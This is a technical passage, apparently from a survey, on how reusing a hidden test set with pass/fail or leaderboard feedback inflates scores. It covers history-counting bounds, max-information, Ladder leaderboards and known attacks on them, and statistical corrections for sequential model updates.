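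Gallego analyses one such restriction. Suppose a program can recognise instances only by their exact values and can list at most L of them. If no value has a probability above μ, the average inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/n), no matter how the developer uses the test data to choose the program. Gallego likens this to holding a few lottery tickets when a billion numbers are equally likely.

With 2,048 test instances and a program that can list 128 values, the attack gains about 0.14σ in simulation if those 128 values are the only ones that occur and all are equally common. If the instances instead come from a range of about 100,000 values, the attack can gain at most 0.018σ.

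However, this protection disappears once a program can test for ranges. In another of Gallego's simulations, instances came from 25,600 equally likely values and the developer had 50 comparisons. Sorting the values into ranges produced nearly 50 times as much inflation as naming them one by one. Most classifiers can do something similar. An image classifier could group photographs by average brightness without having seen any of the test photographs. The restriction is therefore more plausible for a developer who only adjusts a few training settings than for one who can submit arbitrary code.

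### Many possible answers

The coin-flip examples have two possible labels, which is the easiest case for the developer. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) covers the case of m classes and a developer with no prior knowledge of the correct labels. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the excess after k submissions is at most the greater of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, even if the evaluator releases the full accuracy each time.

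While the first of these terms is the larger, the number of submissions a developer needs to reach a given excess grows at least in proportion to m, the number of classes. This is because scores fluctuate less when right answers are rare. A random list is right on about one item in m, and its number of right answers varies by about √(n/m), so the developer has less chance variation to exploit. This matters more than the extra information in each label, which grows only logarithmically with m and is still only about ten bits for 1,000 classes.

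Feldman and colleagues found no attack that reached their limit. Their best efficient method achieved only √(k/(m²n)), and they posed the gap as an open problem. Acharya and Suresh closed it the same year, up to logarithmic factors, with two methods. The block method, in which the developer chooses between just two of the m classes in each block, reaches the limit for small k, and the second method reaches it for large k. On 4,000 test items, about 100 submissions of the block method would inflate the score by 6.3 points with two equally likely classes and by 2.8 points with ten.

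The second term, k/n, becomes the larger one when k exceeds about n/m. Beyond that point, the developer gains roughly one test item per submission, and adding classes gives little extra protection. With 50,000 items and 1,000 classes, this happens after only about 50 submissions.

Those are the dimensions of ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, on which Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit as much as they could. They started with a standard image classifier that was right on 75.1% of the test images, and simulated an attack with 5,200 submissions in which the developer learned the exact accuracy each time. Using the classifier's confidence in each class as prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 0.42 percentage points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the classifier's confidence was lowest increased the gain to 1.44 points. The most effective version also restricted the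 choice for each image to the two classes the classifier rated most likely, and gained 3.0 points.

That is small for 5,200 submissions, but it is almost three times the 1.1 points that the plain union bound would allow for the same number of models fixed in advance, at a failure probability of 0.05. The best version worked because it turned a problem with 1,000 classes into one with two. Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend reading n in their formula as the number of items that are hard to classify, and m as the number of labels that remain plausible for each. A test with 1,000 possible answers per item offers little extra protection if a decent model can narrow nearly every item to two.

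## Counting every feedback history: the bound that replaces the plain one

The evaluator can restore the guarantee by counting every model the developer might have submitted, including those that the actual verdicts never led to. This set of models is large but finite, and it does not depend on the hidden labels.

### The tree of possible models

The developer submits the first model before hearing any verdict, so there is only one possible first model. There are two possible second models, one after a pass and one after a fail. There are four possible third models, one for each of the histories pass-pass, pass-fail, fail-pass and fail-fail. Each further submission doubles the number, so for H submissions the total is

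1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1

These models form a tree, as in the 2019 paper on ease.ml/meter, with the first model at the root and a branch for each possible signal. In the three-example case, the root is 111, a pass leads to 110 and a fail leads to 000. The hidden labels determined which branch the developer followed, but the developer could have written down all three lists before the evaluator drew any labels.

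Real developers do not plan every branch in advance, but the argument still holds as long as the history, together with things unrelated to the test data, determines which model comes next. For example, someone could reset an AI agent, restart it with the same random seed, give it an invented string of verdicts and see which model it produced. With enough time, they could build the whole tree this way without using the test set.

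Every model in the tree is therefore fixed before the evaluator draws the test data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. Adding up their chances gives

P(some model in the tree overshoots by ε or more) ≤ (2^H − 1) · exp(−2nε²)

All H models the developer submits are in the tree, whatever the verdicts turn out to be. So if no model in the tree overshoots, no submitted model does. This gives the history-counting bound, which Gallego proves in the same way for automated keep-if-better loops.

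If several histories lead to the same model, the evaluator needs to count that model only once. A search over a grid of 1,000 configurations fixed in advance can submit only 1,000 different models, even though the tree for 32 submissions has more than four billion positions. The plain union bound therefore still covers this search.

### The general theorem

Dwork and colleagues prove a version that works for any message with a limited number of possible values. Let S be the test set and A(S) the message that the developer receives about it, which comes from a finite set Y. For each possible message y, let R(y) be the collection of test sets on which the developer's response to y would get a misleading score. Suppose that for every fixed y, the probability that S falls in R(y) is at most β. Then

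P(S is in R(A(S))) ≤ |Y| · β

where |Y| is the number of possible messages.

To prove the bound, suppose S is in R(A(S)). Then S is in R(y) for y = A(S), the message the developer received. The probability that S is in R(A(S)) is therefore at most the probability that S is in at least one of the collections R(y). By the union bound, that probability is at most the sum of |Y| terms, each no larger than β.

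In the three-example case, the message is the verdict on 111, so |Y| = 2. If "misleading" means a perfect score, each fixed list has β = 1/8, and the theorem limits the second submission's chance of a perfect score to 2/8. Adding 1/8 for the first submission gives 3/8. This equals the true probability because each of the three lists is perfect for a different set of labels, and the developer submits each list whenever it would be perfect.

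The theorem extends to longer exchanges because each pass/fail verdict doubles the number of possible messages. Before the last of H submissions, the developer has received H − 1 verdicts, which together form one of 2^(H−1) possible messages. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. The test examples need to be independent only for Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the value of β.

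### How many examples feedback costs

Setting the history-counting bound equal to δ gives the sample size. Rounding 2^H − 1 up to 2^H makes almost no difference, so

n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

H is inside a logarithm in the plain formula but outside it in the new one. At a tolerance of 5 points, 139 extra examples allow twice as many models under the plain formula, but only one more model with feedback. At the same tolerance and δ = 0.0001, a test set of 10,000 examples is enough to certify about 5 × 10¹⁷ models fixed in advance, but only 58 models submitted one at a time with a verdict after each, because the tree for 59 models would have more than 5 × 10¹⁷ positions.

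For 32 models and δ = 0.0001, Renggli and colleagues calculate that the evaluator needs 6,279 examples at a tolerance of 5 points and about 157,000 at 1 point. Both figures are about two and a half times what 32 models would need without feedback. At two seconds per label, one person would take three and a half hours to label the smaller set and 87 hours to label the larger one. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models reasonable for many users, so they count 157,000 as impractical.

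As with a single model, a bound based on the exact binomial distribution reduces the number of test examples needed. In the running example, about 3,750 are then enough for 32 models with feedback.

An alternative is to draw a fresh test set for every model. Each model is then independent of the data used to test it, but each test set must be large enough that its chance of failure is at most δ/H. The table compares the total number of labelled examples each approach needs at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001.

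| Models (H) | One test set, no feedback | One test set, verdict after each model | Fresh test set for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,303 | 3,229 | 23,030 |
| 32 | 2,536 | 6,279 | 81,152 |
| 100 | 2,764 | 15,706 | 276,400 |
| 1,000 | 3,224 | 140,472 | 3,224,000 |

Reusing one test set takes far fewer examples because the ln(1/δ) term, which comes from requiring high confidence, enters only once. With fresh test sets, it enters again for every model. Smith ranks the two approaches the same way by error. For k adaptive questions, splitting the data into k parts gives an error of order √(k log k / n), slightly worse than the √(k/n) from reuse. With fresh test sets, however, the evaluator can give the developer the full results and even the labels after each test, since the evaluator won't use that test set again.

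The formula also shows when a test set is too small to reuse. Gallego considers ten rounds of one-bit feedback on a benchmark with only three test configurations, at a failure probability of 0.05. The tolerance is then 1.33 times the full range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations.

### Comparing models that rarely disagree

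Developers who maintain a working system usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, often by only one or two points. This is harder than checking a single accuracy because, in the basic method of Renggli and colleagues, the evaluator estimates the two accuracies separately, each to within half the tolerance. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples needed. With feedback and a tolerance of 1 point, 32 comparisons need about 642,000 examples.

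Most of those examples are unnecessary if the two versions nearly always give the same answer. Each test example scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on at most a share p of cases, at least a share 1 − p of the scores are 0, so the average fluctuates very little when p is small. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't reflect this, because it uses only the range from −1 to +1.

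Bennett's inequality, published in 1962, does take it into account. Applied to these scores, it gives

P(measured difference is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−n · p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

When ε is small compared with p, the exponent is close to −nε²/(2p). Hoeffding's inequality gives −nε²/2 for the same scores, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to p. With p = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1 point, Renggli and colleagues calculate that 32 comparisons need 29,000 examples without feedback and 67,000 with it, each about a tenth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires.

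The saving also works with history counting, because each history fixes both the new version and the old one it has to beat. In slides on the system, Renggli and colleagues compare three methods for a requirement that sets both a minimum improvement and a limit of 10% on changed predictions. Fresh test sets would take about 7.5 million examples, history counting about 609,000, and history counting with Bennett's inequality about 63,000.

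The evaluator can check the limit on disagreement without labels, by running both versions on unlabelled cases and comparing their answers. The evaluator then needs labels only where the two disagree. Renggli and colleagues put this at 2,188 labels per new version, but their formula for that figure doesn't include the number of versions. With the 67,000 examples that 32 rounds of feedback require, a version that changes 10% of the answers could need up to about 6,700 labels, minus any the evaluator already has from earlier rounds.

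They tried the system on eight versions of an emotion classifier from a 2019 competition to label chat messages as happy, sad, angry or other. The test set had 5,509 items. Each new version had to beat the previous one by 2 points, which made seven comparisons, and no two versions differed on more than 10% of their answers. With a failure probability of 0.002 and a tolerance of 2 points, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples without feedback and about 58,000 with it. With Bennett's inequality, the 5,509 items were enough for a tolerance of 2 points without feedback and 2.2 points with it.

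All three variants of the test would have kept the seventh version of the system and rejected the eighth, consistent with how test accuracy changed between versions. The organisers published the test data only after the competition, so the developers built all eight versions without feedback. The trial therefore shows that the required sample sizes are practical, but it could not show whether pass/fail feedback would have led to overfitting.

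### How much of the bound an attack can use up

The boosting attack, which combines random guesses by majority vote, leaves little room for a better proof to reduce the number of examples needed. With 4,000 examples, 400 verdicts and a failure probability of 0.05, the history-counting bound allows a gap of 18.7 percentage points between test and true accuracy, and the attack produces a gap of about 10 points.

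For large k, the bound and the boosting attack's gap grow at the same rate. The bound allows a gap of about 0.59 × √(k/n), and the attack achieves 0.32 × √(k/n). In Acharya and Suresh's block method, the developer keeps whichever answer scores better in each block of test items. This method achieves a larger gap than the boosting attack, 0.40 × √(k/n), or 12.6 points in this example.

At a tolerance of 5 points, history counting requires 139 examples per verdict, while the block method shows that any guarantee covering every possible developer needs at least about 64. A better proof could therefore cut the number of examples by at most a little more than half, as long as the evaluator keeps releasing exact verdicts on unrestricted models. To save more, the evaluator must release less information, for instance by retiring the test set after the first pass.

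Most developers are not trying to overfit. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, say the method's main limitation is that it requires a larger test set to protect against a developer who deliberately works against the test. They suggest that a realistic model of developer behavior could reduce the size required. But a guarantee based on such a model would hold only for developers who behaved as it assumed, whereas the history-counting bound holds whatever the developer's strategy or intentions.

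### Measuring the leak in bits

History counting treats every verdict as a full bit, even if everyone could have predicted it. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure instead how much information the choice of model actually contains about the chance variation in the scores. Let I be this mutual information, in natural units. If each candidate's score fluctuates no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

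average inflation ≤ σ √(2I)

For accuracy on n examples, σ is at most 1/(2√n), so the right-hand side is at most √(I/(2n)). This form gave the 1.4-point limit on the effect of a single verdict.

Learning that the developer chose a particular model changes the probabilities of that model's possible scores, because some test sets make the choice more likely than others. Raising the score's average by t requires a change of at least t²/(2σ²) in relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, so a score with narrower fluctuations requires a larger change. These changes average at most I over the models that the developer might choose, so the average inflation cannot exceed σ√(2I).

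A string of k verdicts contains at most k bits, or k ln 2 natural units, so the average inflation is at most √(k ln 2 / (2n)). For 400 verdicts and 4,000 examples, this bound is 18.6 points, close to the 18.7 from counting histories. The information bound is much smaller when verdicts are predictable. If each of the 400 verdicts adds only 0.08 bits to what the earlier ones revealed, the total is 32 bits and the bound falls to 5.3 points.

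Russo and Zou also show that a real difference in quality reduces the bias. They simulated 1,000 noisy estimates, 999 of them with a true value of zero, and always selected the largest. As they raised the other's true value from 1 to 4 standard deviations, both the bias and the bound fell, because the selection became predictable and depended less on the noise.

### Why rare failures need a stricter measure

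An evaluator who has promised a failure probability of 0.0001 cannot rely on mutual information alone. Suppose a faulty server sends the developer all 1,843 hidden labels at random once in 1,000 times, and otherwise sends nothing. If the labels are coin flips, the average leak is 1,843/1,000, or about 1.8 bits. A developer who copies the labels whenever they arrive gains 50 points of test accuracy on those occasions, but only 0.05 points on average. The chance of a grossly misleading score is still 1 in 1,000, ten times what the evaluator promised.

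Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to deal with such cases. It is the smallest k for which

P(S = x | message = y) ≤ 2^k · P(S = x)

for every possible test set x and every possible message y. Mutual information averages over messages, while max-information takes the worst one. When the faulty server sends the labels, the probability of the true set of labels jumps from 2^(−1843) to 1, so the max-information is 1,843 bits. For a verdict with a 1% chance of a pass, it is 6.6 bits instead of the average of 0.08.

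The simple rule for rare events holds under this definition. Suppose a message has max-information k, and for each fixed message, the developer's response has a misleading score with probability at most β. Then the actual probability of a misleading score is at most 2^k · β.

The strict definition is often too pessimistic, so Dwork and colleagues also define an approximate version. The evaluator can set aside unlikely events with a total probability of β′ if they add β′ to the failure probability. For the faulty server, setting aside the 1-in-1,000 event leaves a max-information of zero and correctly raises the failure probability by 0.001.

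A string of H verdicts has approximate max-information of at most H + log₂(1/β′) bits. When the evaluator releases only verdicts, using max-information raises the number of examples needed in the running example with 32 models from 6,279 to about 8,400. But max-information bounds can be added across different kinds of release. If an evaluator sends verdicts at one stage and scores with random noise at another, the max-information of the whole exchange is at most the sum of the two, however the developer uses the first stage to plan the second.

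A limit on mutual information is still somewhat useful for rare failures, because it can be converted into a limit on approximate max-information. The resulting limit is much looser, since an average of k bits allows leaks of about k/β′ bits with probability β′. Even so, *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows that this conversion gives a much better correction for significance tests than the one Russo and Zou derived directly.

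### What the evaluator must ensure

The history-counting bound makes no assumption about the developer's methods, but it does depend on how the evaluator runs the test.

The evaluator must set the number of submissions before drawing the test data. The developer may stop early, because the submitted models are still in the tree. Allowing more submissions because the results look promising makes the tree larger than the one the evaluator counted. In the ease.ml systems, the user specifies this number at the start, and the system prompts for a new test set once it is reached.

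An evaluator who cannot limit the number of submissions in advance can let the tolerance grow with each one instead. One way is to reserve a share δ/(t(t + 1)) of the failure probability for all the models that could be submitted t-th. These shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of submissions. With 6,279 examples and δ = 0.0001, the tolerance is 2.8 points for the first model, 5.5 points for the 32nd and 8.3 points for the 100th.

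Second, everything else that shapes the developer's choices must be independent of the test data. Renggli and colleagues assume a developer whose decisions are deterministic or pseudo-random. Gallego's proof also covers genuine randomness, using the same conditioning argument that handles random starting values for a single model. New training data and ideas from new research papers are also harmless if they are independent of the hidden examples.

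When teams that use the same test set share their verdicts, the evaluator needs more examples. Suppose two teams submit 32 models each, at a tolerance of 5 points. If they never communicate, their feedback histories form two separate trees, and the evaluator needs 6,417 examples, only 138 more than for one team. If they share their verdicts, each team's next model may depend on both teams' results, so the evaluator must plan for a single series of 64 submissions, which takes 10,715 examples.

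Third, the verdicts must be the only information about the test data that reaches the developer. An error log that quotes a failed test item, or a labeller who discusses difficult cases with the developer, creates histories that the evaluator has not counted. The ease.ml/meter system encrypts the test set so that only the labellers can read it, and its guarantee assumes that labellers and developers do not communicate outside the system. Bertran and colleagues also enforced the restriction in software, because telling an AI agent not to look at the validation data would not have been enough for the proof.

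The test examples must also remain representative of the cases people will use the model on. Renggli and colleagues note that their method cannot detect a change in the population over time. If customers start writing about new products halfway through a series of 32 submissions, the test set still measures accuracy on the old mix of messages.

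## Release rules that make a test set last longer

The history-counting bound requires more examples as the number of possible verdict strings grows. An evaluator can therefore use fewer examples by choosing a release rule that makes most of those strings impossible, while still telling the developer the verdict on every submission.

### Retiring the test set at the first pass

The simplest rule of this kind is to withdraw the test set as soon as a model passes. While the set is in use, the developer then sees only fails, so there is only one possible second model, built after one fail, and only one possible third model, built after two. H submissions can therefore lead to only H possible models instead of 2^H − 1, and the plain union bound again gives the required sample size.

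Renggli and colleagues describe this rule in ease.ml/ci as a "hybrid" between full feedback and none. For 32 submissions, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, it requires 2,536 examples, compared with 6,279 for a test set that stays in use after a pass.

In the three-example case, the developer submitted 111, followed by 110 after a pass or 000 after a fail. If the evaluator retires the labels after a pass, it never scores 110 against them. A submission can then be perfect only if the labels are 111 or 000, which has probability 2/8, equal to the plain union bound's limit.

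The developer still learns something from the pass, but once the evaluator retires the test set, no later model is tested on the same labels. The evaluator can even give the developer the retired set, with its labels, to use in developing the next model.

The drawback is that the set may not last for H submissions. If the first model passes, the evaluator has labelled 2,536 examples for a single verdict. Suppose the evaluator replaces the set after each pass and splits the failure probability among the sets. Over 32 submissions, one pass along the way means two sets and about 5,300 examples, which is still fewer than the 6,279 needed for one large set. Two passes mean three sets and about 8,300 examples, which is more than the large set needs.

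Renggli and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for tests that are hard to pass. Their example is a requirement that a new version beat the old one by 10 percentage points, which may take a developer many attempts. If nearly every model passes, the evaluator can reverse the rule and retire the set at the first fail, so the only possible history while the set is in use is a run of passes.

### Allowing a few passes

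An evaluator who finds retirement at the first pass too wasteful can retire the set at the B-th pass instead. Each model that the developer might submit then corresponds to a short list of numbers: the positions of the earlier passes, followed by the model's own position. The list 3, 8, 20, for example, stands for the model that the developer would submit 20th if only the third and eighth submissions had passed. No list can have more than B entries, so the number of possible models is

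C(H, 1) + C(H, 2) + … + C(H, B)

where C(H, k) is the number of ways to choose k submissions out of H. With B = 1 this is H, and with B = H it is 2^H − 1, so the formula covers everything between the plain bound and full history counting. The table gives the examples needed at a tolerance of 5 points and δ = 0.0001.

| Passes before retirement (B) | Examples for 32 submissions | Examples for 1,000 submissions |
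|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,536 | 3,224 |
| 2 | 3,096 | 4,467 |
| 3 | 3,565 | 5,629 |
| 5 | 4,323 | 7,792 |
| 10 | 5,541 | 12,630 |
| No limit | 6,279 | 140,472 |

Limiting passes reduces the number of examples needed moderately for a short series of submissions and greatly for a long one. With 1,000 submissions and at most five passes, the evaluator needs about one-eighteenth of the examples that unrestricted verdicts would require. An expected fail adds almost nothing to the number needed, while each additional pass allowed adds at most ln(H)/(2ε²) examples, or about 1,400 when H is 1,000.

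### When the rare answer is a fail

Dwork and colleagues use the same count in an algorithm called SparseValidate, but there the rare answer is a failure. An analyst works freely on training data and uses the holdout only to check whether the results hold up, and most checks should succeed. The algorithm returns 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, and it stops after m questions or B failures, whichever comes first.

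Suppose any question fixed in advance returns 1 with probability at most β. Before a given question, the analyst has seen a string of answers with at most B ones, and there are at most m^B such strings. The probability that an adaptively chosen question returns 1 is therefore at most m^B · β.

If the question is whether a model's holdout accuracy is off by τ or more, Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2 exp(−2τ²n). Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping B below τ²n / ln m. The factor m^B then cancels at most half of the exponent, which leaves a probability of at most 2 exp(−τ²n). With n = 10,000 examples, a tolerance of τ = 0.05 and m = 1,000 questions, this limit allows three failures.

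SparseValidate can answer any yes/no question, including ones that aren't about accuracy, because the proof relies only on counting answers, regardless of how they were computed. For example, an analyst could ask whether a procedure for selecting variables picks largely the same ones on the holdout as on the training data. When a check fails, however, the analyst learns only that something is wrong, not what the correct value is, and an analyst who asks many questions that fail will soon exhaust the budget.

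### A one-bit Ladder

The rules so far suit a fixed pass mark. Many developers want to know instead whether a new model beats their best one, and Bertran and colleagues adapt the counting argument to that question. Their evaluator keeps a record of the best model so far and does the following for each submission:

1. Compute the new model's error on the hidden examples.
2. If it is lower than the record, store the new model as the best and answer "improved".
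3. Otherwise leave the record alone and answer "not improved".
4. Stop after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The evaluator has to fix T and K before seeing the data. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. To identify the model that makes the j-th improvement, it is therefore enough to say where improvements 2 to j fell among the other T − 1 submissions. There are at most

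N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possibilities. If the evaluator reserves a share δ_j of the failure probability for the j-th improvement, that model's test accuracy is within

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy, and with probability at least 1 − δ this holds for all the improvements at once.

Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 examples on some of their tasks, with 50 submissions, seven improvements and a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally. The margins then grow as follows:

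| Improvement | Possible histories (N_j) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Counting all 2^50 strings of verdicts would give every model a margin of 6.2 points. The formula gives smaller margins partly because it covers only models that became the best so far. A rejected model may be better than its score suggested, but that rarely matters to an evaluator who will deploy only the winner. For accurate classifiers, an exact binomial calculation narrows the margins further. At a measured accuracy of 94%, the last margin shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above it.

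How long seven improvements last depends on how the developer works. Fifty unrelated models of equal quality would set a new best score only 4.5 times on average, since the t-th model has a 1 in t chance of being the best so far. A developer who makes small changes to the current best model would use up all seven improvements after about 13 submissions, because even a worthless change beats the old score about half the time. The limit therefore stops the kind of loop that accumulates lucky gains, but only by ending the use of the test set.

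### The original Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the first Ladder for competitions, where entrants expect to see a score. It displays the best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats the displayed score by more than a set step, η. It rounds the new score to a multiple of η before displaying it. If η is 1 point and the displayed accuracy is 85%, a submission that scores 85.7% leaves the display unchanged, while one that scores 86.4% changes it to 86%.

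Blum and Hardt set a weaker accuracy requirement for this display than the history-counting bound sets for a test set. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can give accurate scores to many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't have to score every model accurately. Its leaderboard error is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true score of the best model submitted so far. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this idea the leaderboard principle.

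The proof again counts the nodes of a tree, but each branch now carries a displayed score instead of a verdict. Every change moves the display by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η changes, however many submissions there are. To identify any model in the tree, it is enough to give its position in the series, the positions of the earlier changes and the score displayed after each. For k submissions this takes at most

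(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits

With steps of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, that is 358 bits. An unrestricted pass/fail verdict on each submission would give a developer almost 1,000 bits. The Ladder reveals less, even though it releases scores, because it releases no new score for most submissions.

With B bits there are at most 2^B models in the tree, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cover them all. The remaining task is to choose the step. A large step makes the display coarse. A small step allows more changes, and with them more possible histories, which adds an error of roughly √(log(kn)/(ηn)). Setting the two errors equal gives a leaderboard error of order

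(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error can grow with √k if every score is released. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if all the models are fixed in advance.

The right step is hard to know before a real contest, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new model example by example with the best one so far, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. This resembles a significance test at the 15% level. They present it as a heuristic, since the test's assumptions fail once entrants respond to the displayed scores.

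This automatic version is the one that withstood the boosting attack in Blum and Hardt's simulation. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so k random lists produce only about log k records, and the attacker has little to combine. The rule also hardly changed the rankings of honest entrants when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Among the top ten, only a few neighbouring teams swapped places.

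### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder compares each submission with the best earlier one from the same account. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission has no earlier best, so the Ladder displays every score. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated this with 1,000 test items, and the boosting attack raised the displayed accuracy of random guesses from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. For an entrant with M accounts and k submissions on n test items, Zheng proves an error bound of order (M log(k)/n)^(1/3), which grows faster with the number of accounts than with the number of submissions.

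Blum and Hardt pointed out that running one Ladder per team assumes that nobody uses several accounts. Their alternative runs one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard and checks every submission against all of them, so it doesn't matter who sent the submission.

Zheng also found a way to exploit the automatic step. The attacker starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros and swaps one 1 with one 0. If the swap corrects both answers, the score rises by 2/n. The standard deviation of the differences is about √(2/n), which makes the required improvement only √2/n, so the submission counts as a new record. The attacker keeps the swap and tries another. Because the threshold shrinks with the size of the change, it lets through the tiny gains that the Ladder is supposed to hide.

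Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked a Ladder on small samples. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 variables, none of which had a real relation to the quantity entrants had to predict. About a third of the cases served as the leaderboard. The score was a squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average would score 1.

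A simple attack submitted one model per variable and combined the 30 variables with the best displayed scores. It failed because the Ladder showed the same score for every submission after the last record score, so the attacker could not tell the remaining variables apart.

The successful attack, called step-forward, builds a model one variable at a time. The attacker submits a model for each variable and notes which variable caused the last change in the leaderboard display. In the next round, every model contains that variable plus one other, and the attacker again keeps the variable that caused the last change. After ten rounds, the model had an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard, although its expected error on fresh data was close to 1.

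This took nearly 10,000 submissions, which few contests would allow. It doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, which gives no useful guarantee for a leaderboard of about 40 cases. In further tests on data from an Alzheimer's disease challenge, overfitting fell when each change required stronger evidence.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues blame the attack on the release of the actual score, and propose releasing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead. But the attacker only needs to know which submission set the last record, and a bare "improved" would reveal that too. Under the one-bit rule, the cap on improvements would stop the attack, because ten rounds require at least ten records and the test would end at the seventh.

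Even without an attacker, the Ladder needs a very large test set to be precise. Because the error shrinks with the cube root of n, halving it takes eight times as many examples. Zheng estimates that an error of 1 percentage point requires a million examples and considers this impossible for most competitions. That estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. With them included, Zheng's inequality requires about 22 million examples for 1,000 submissions and a failure probability of 0.0001.

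Plain history counting, with a pass/fail verdict on every model, would need 3.5 million examples for the same number of submissions and a 1-point tolerance. The Ladder's bound requires fewer examples than plain history counting only after roughly 8,000 submissions. These are upper bounds, and Zheng notes that the Ladder may work better than its bound implies. But an evaluator who wants a guarantee for a few dozen or a few hundred models gets a stronger one from pass/fail verdicts with a limit on passes.

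### Adding noise to the Ladder

Hardt's 2017 version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison between the new score and the old record, and also adds noise to any score it displays. This reduces the leaderboard error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), again ignoring logarithms. If we ignore constants too, reducing the error to 1 point takes 100,000 examples instead of a million.

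The noise limits how much any single test example can affect what the developer sees, a property called differential privacy. Earlier theorems show that a developer who sees only such outputs is unlikely to arrive at a model whose test accuracy is far from its true accuracy. Hardt chose the noise levels to make the proof work and says they may not work well in practice.

Noise is necessary for this gain. Hardt calls a leaderboard "faithful" if the scores it releases are close to the submissions' actual test scores. Both of Blum and Hardt's versions of the Ladder are faithful. Hardt proves that a faithful leaderboard's error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/3), and supports this with an attack that biases the original Ladder but not the noisy one.

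Improving on n^(−2/5) looks difficult. Hardt shows how to convert any accurate leaderboard into a method that accurately scores every one of a smaller number of models. A better leaderboard would therefore also improve the best known bounds for that more general problem, which researchers had tried to do for several years without success.

### Spreading the permitted error unevenly

The rules above save examples by restricting what the developer is told. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, instead keep the pass/fail verdicts and change how the evaluator divides the failure probability among the possible models. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let makers of medical devices update their machine-learning software. The paper does not represent the agency's views.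 Medical test sets are often small and hard to replace, so a rule that needs tens of thousands of examples is of little use.

For 15 submissions, the tree contains 32,767 possible models. The usual correction divides the failure probability equally among them. If the total is 0.1, each model gets about 3 in a million, so it needs a very good test result to be approved. Most of these shares go to models that the developer will almost certainly never build.

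The proof still works with unequal shares, as long as they add up to the total and the developer fixes them before the test starts. A developer who expects most updates to pass can put more of the permitted error on the branches with many passes. If most updates do pass, the evaluator can approve models on weaker evidence. Otherwise, approvals become harder to get, but the guarantee still holds.

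The evaluator can also pass an approved model's share of the permitted error on to later models, which statisticians call alpha-recycling. If the approved model is acceptable, approving it was not an error, so its share has not been used. If it is unacceptable, the run already contains a wrong approval, and further ones don't affect the guarantee, which limits only the chance that a run contains at least one.

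In the extreme case, the developer puts the entire 0.1 on the first model and, after each approval, passes all of it to the next. Each model is then tested at the full 0.1, but a single fail leaves nothing for the rest. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues guarded against this by having an approved model pass 80% of its share to the next submission, 80% of what remained to the one after that, and so on. This suits a developer whose updates usually pass, while retiring the test set at the first pass suits one whose models usually fail.

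Feng and colleagues add two refinements for models that resemble one another. The first applies during a run of fails. A near-copy of a model that has just failed is unlikely to pass by luck, so the evaluator can test it less strictly without raising the overall risk. For the second, the developer commits in advance to a plan for updating the model that doesn't depend on the verdicts, such as refitting it whenever new data arrive. The evaluator computes the planned models' scores but reveals nothing about them. The closer the real submissions stay to the plan, the smaller the correction they need. If the developer abandons the plan, fewer models are approved, but the error guarantee still holds.

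Their first simulation tested whether the guarantee holds against a developer trying to overfit. The starting model was the formula that had generated the data, so every change made it worse. The test set had 100 observations. The developer made 50 submissions, each nudging the weight of an irrelevant variable up or down. After an approval, the developer kept going in the same direction. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

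An evaluator who tested each change at the 10% level, without correction, approved at least one unacceptable model in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, this evaluator would have concluded that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of wrong approvals to the intended 10%.

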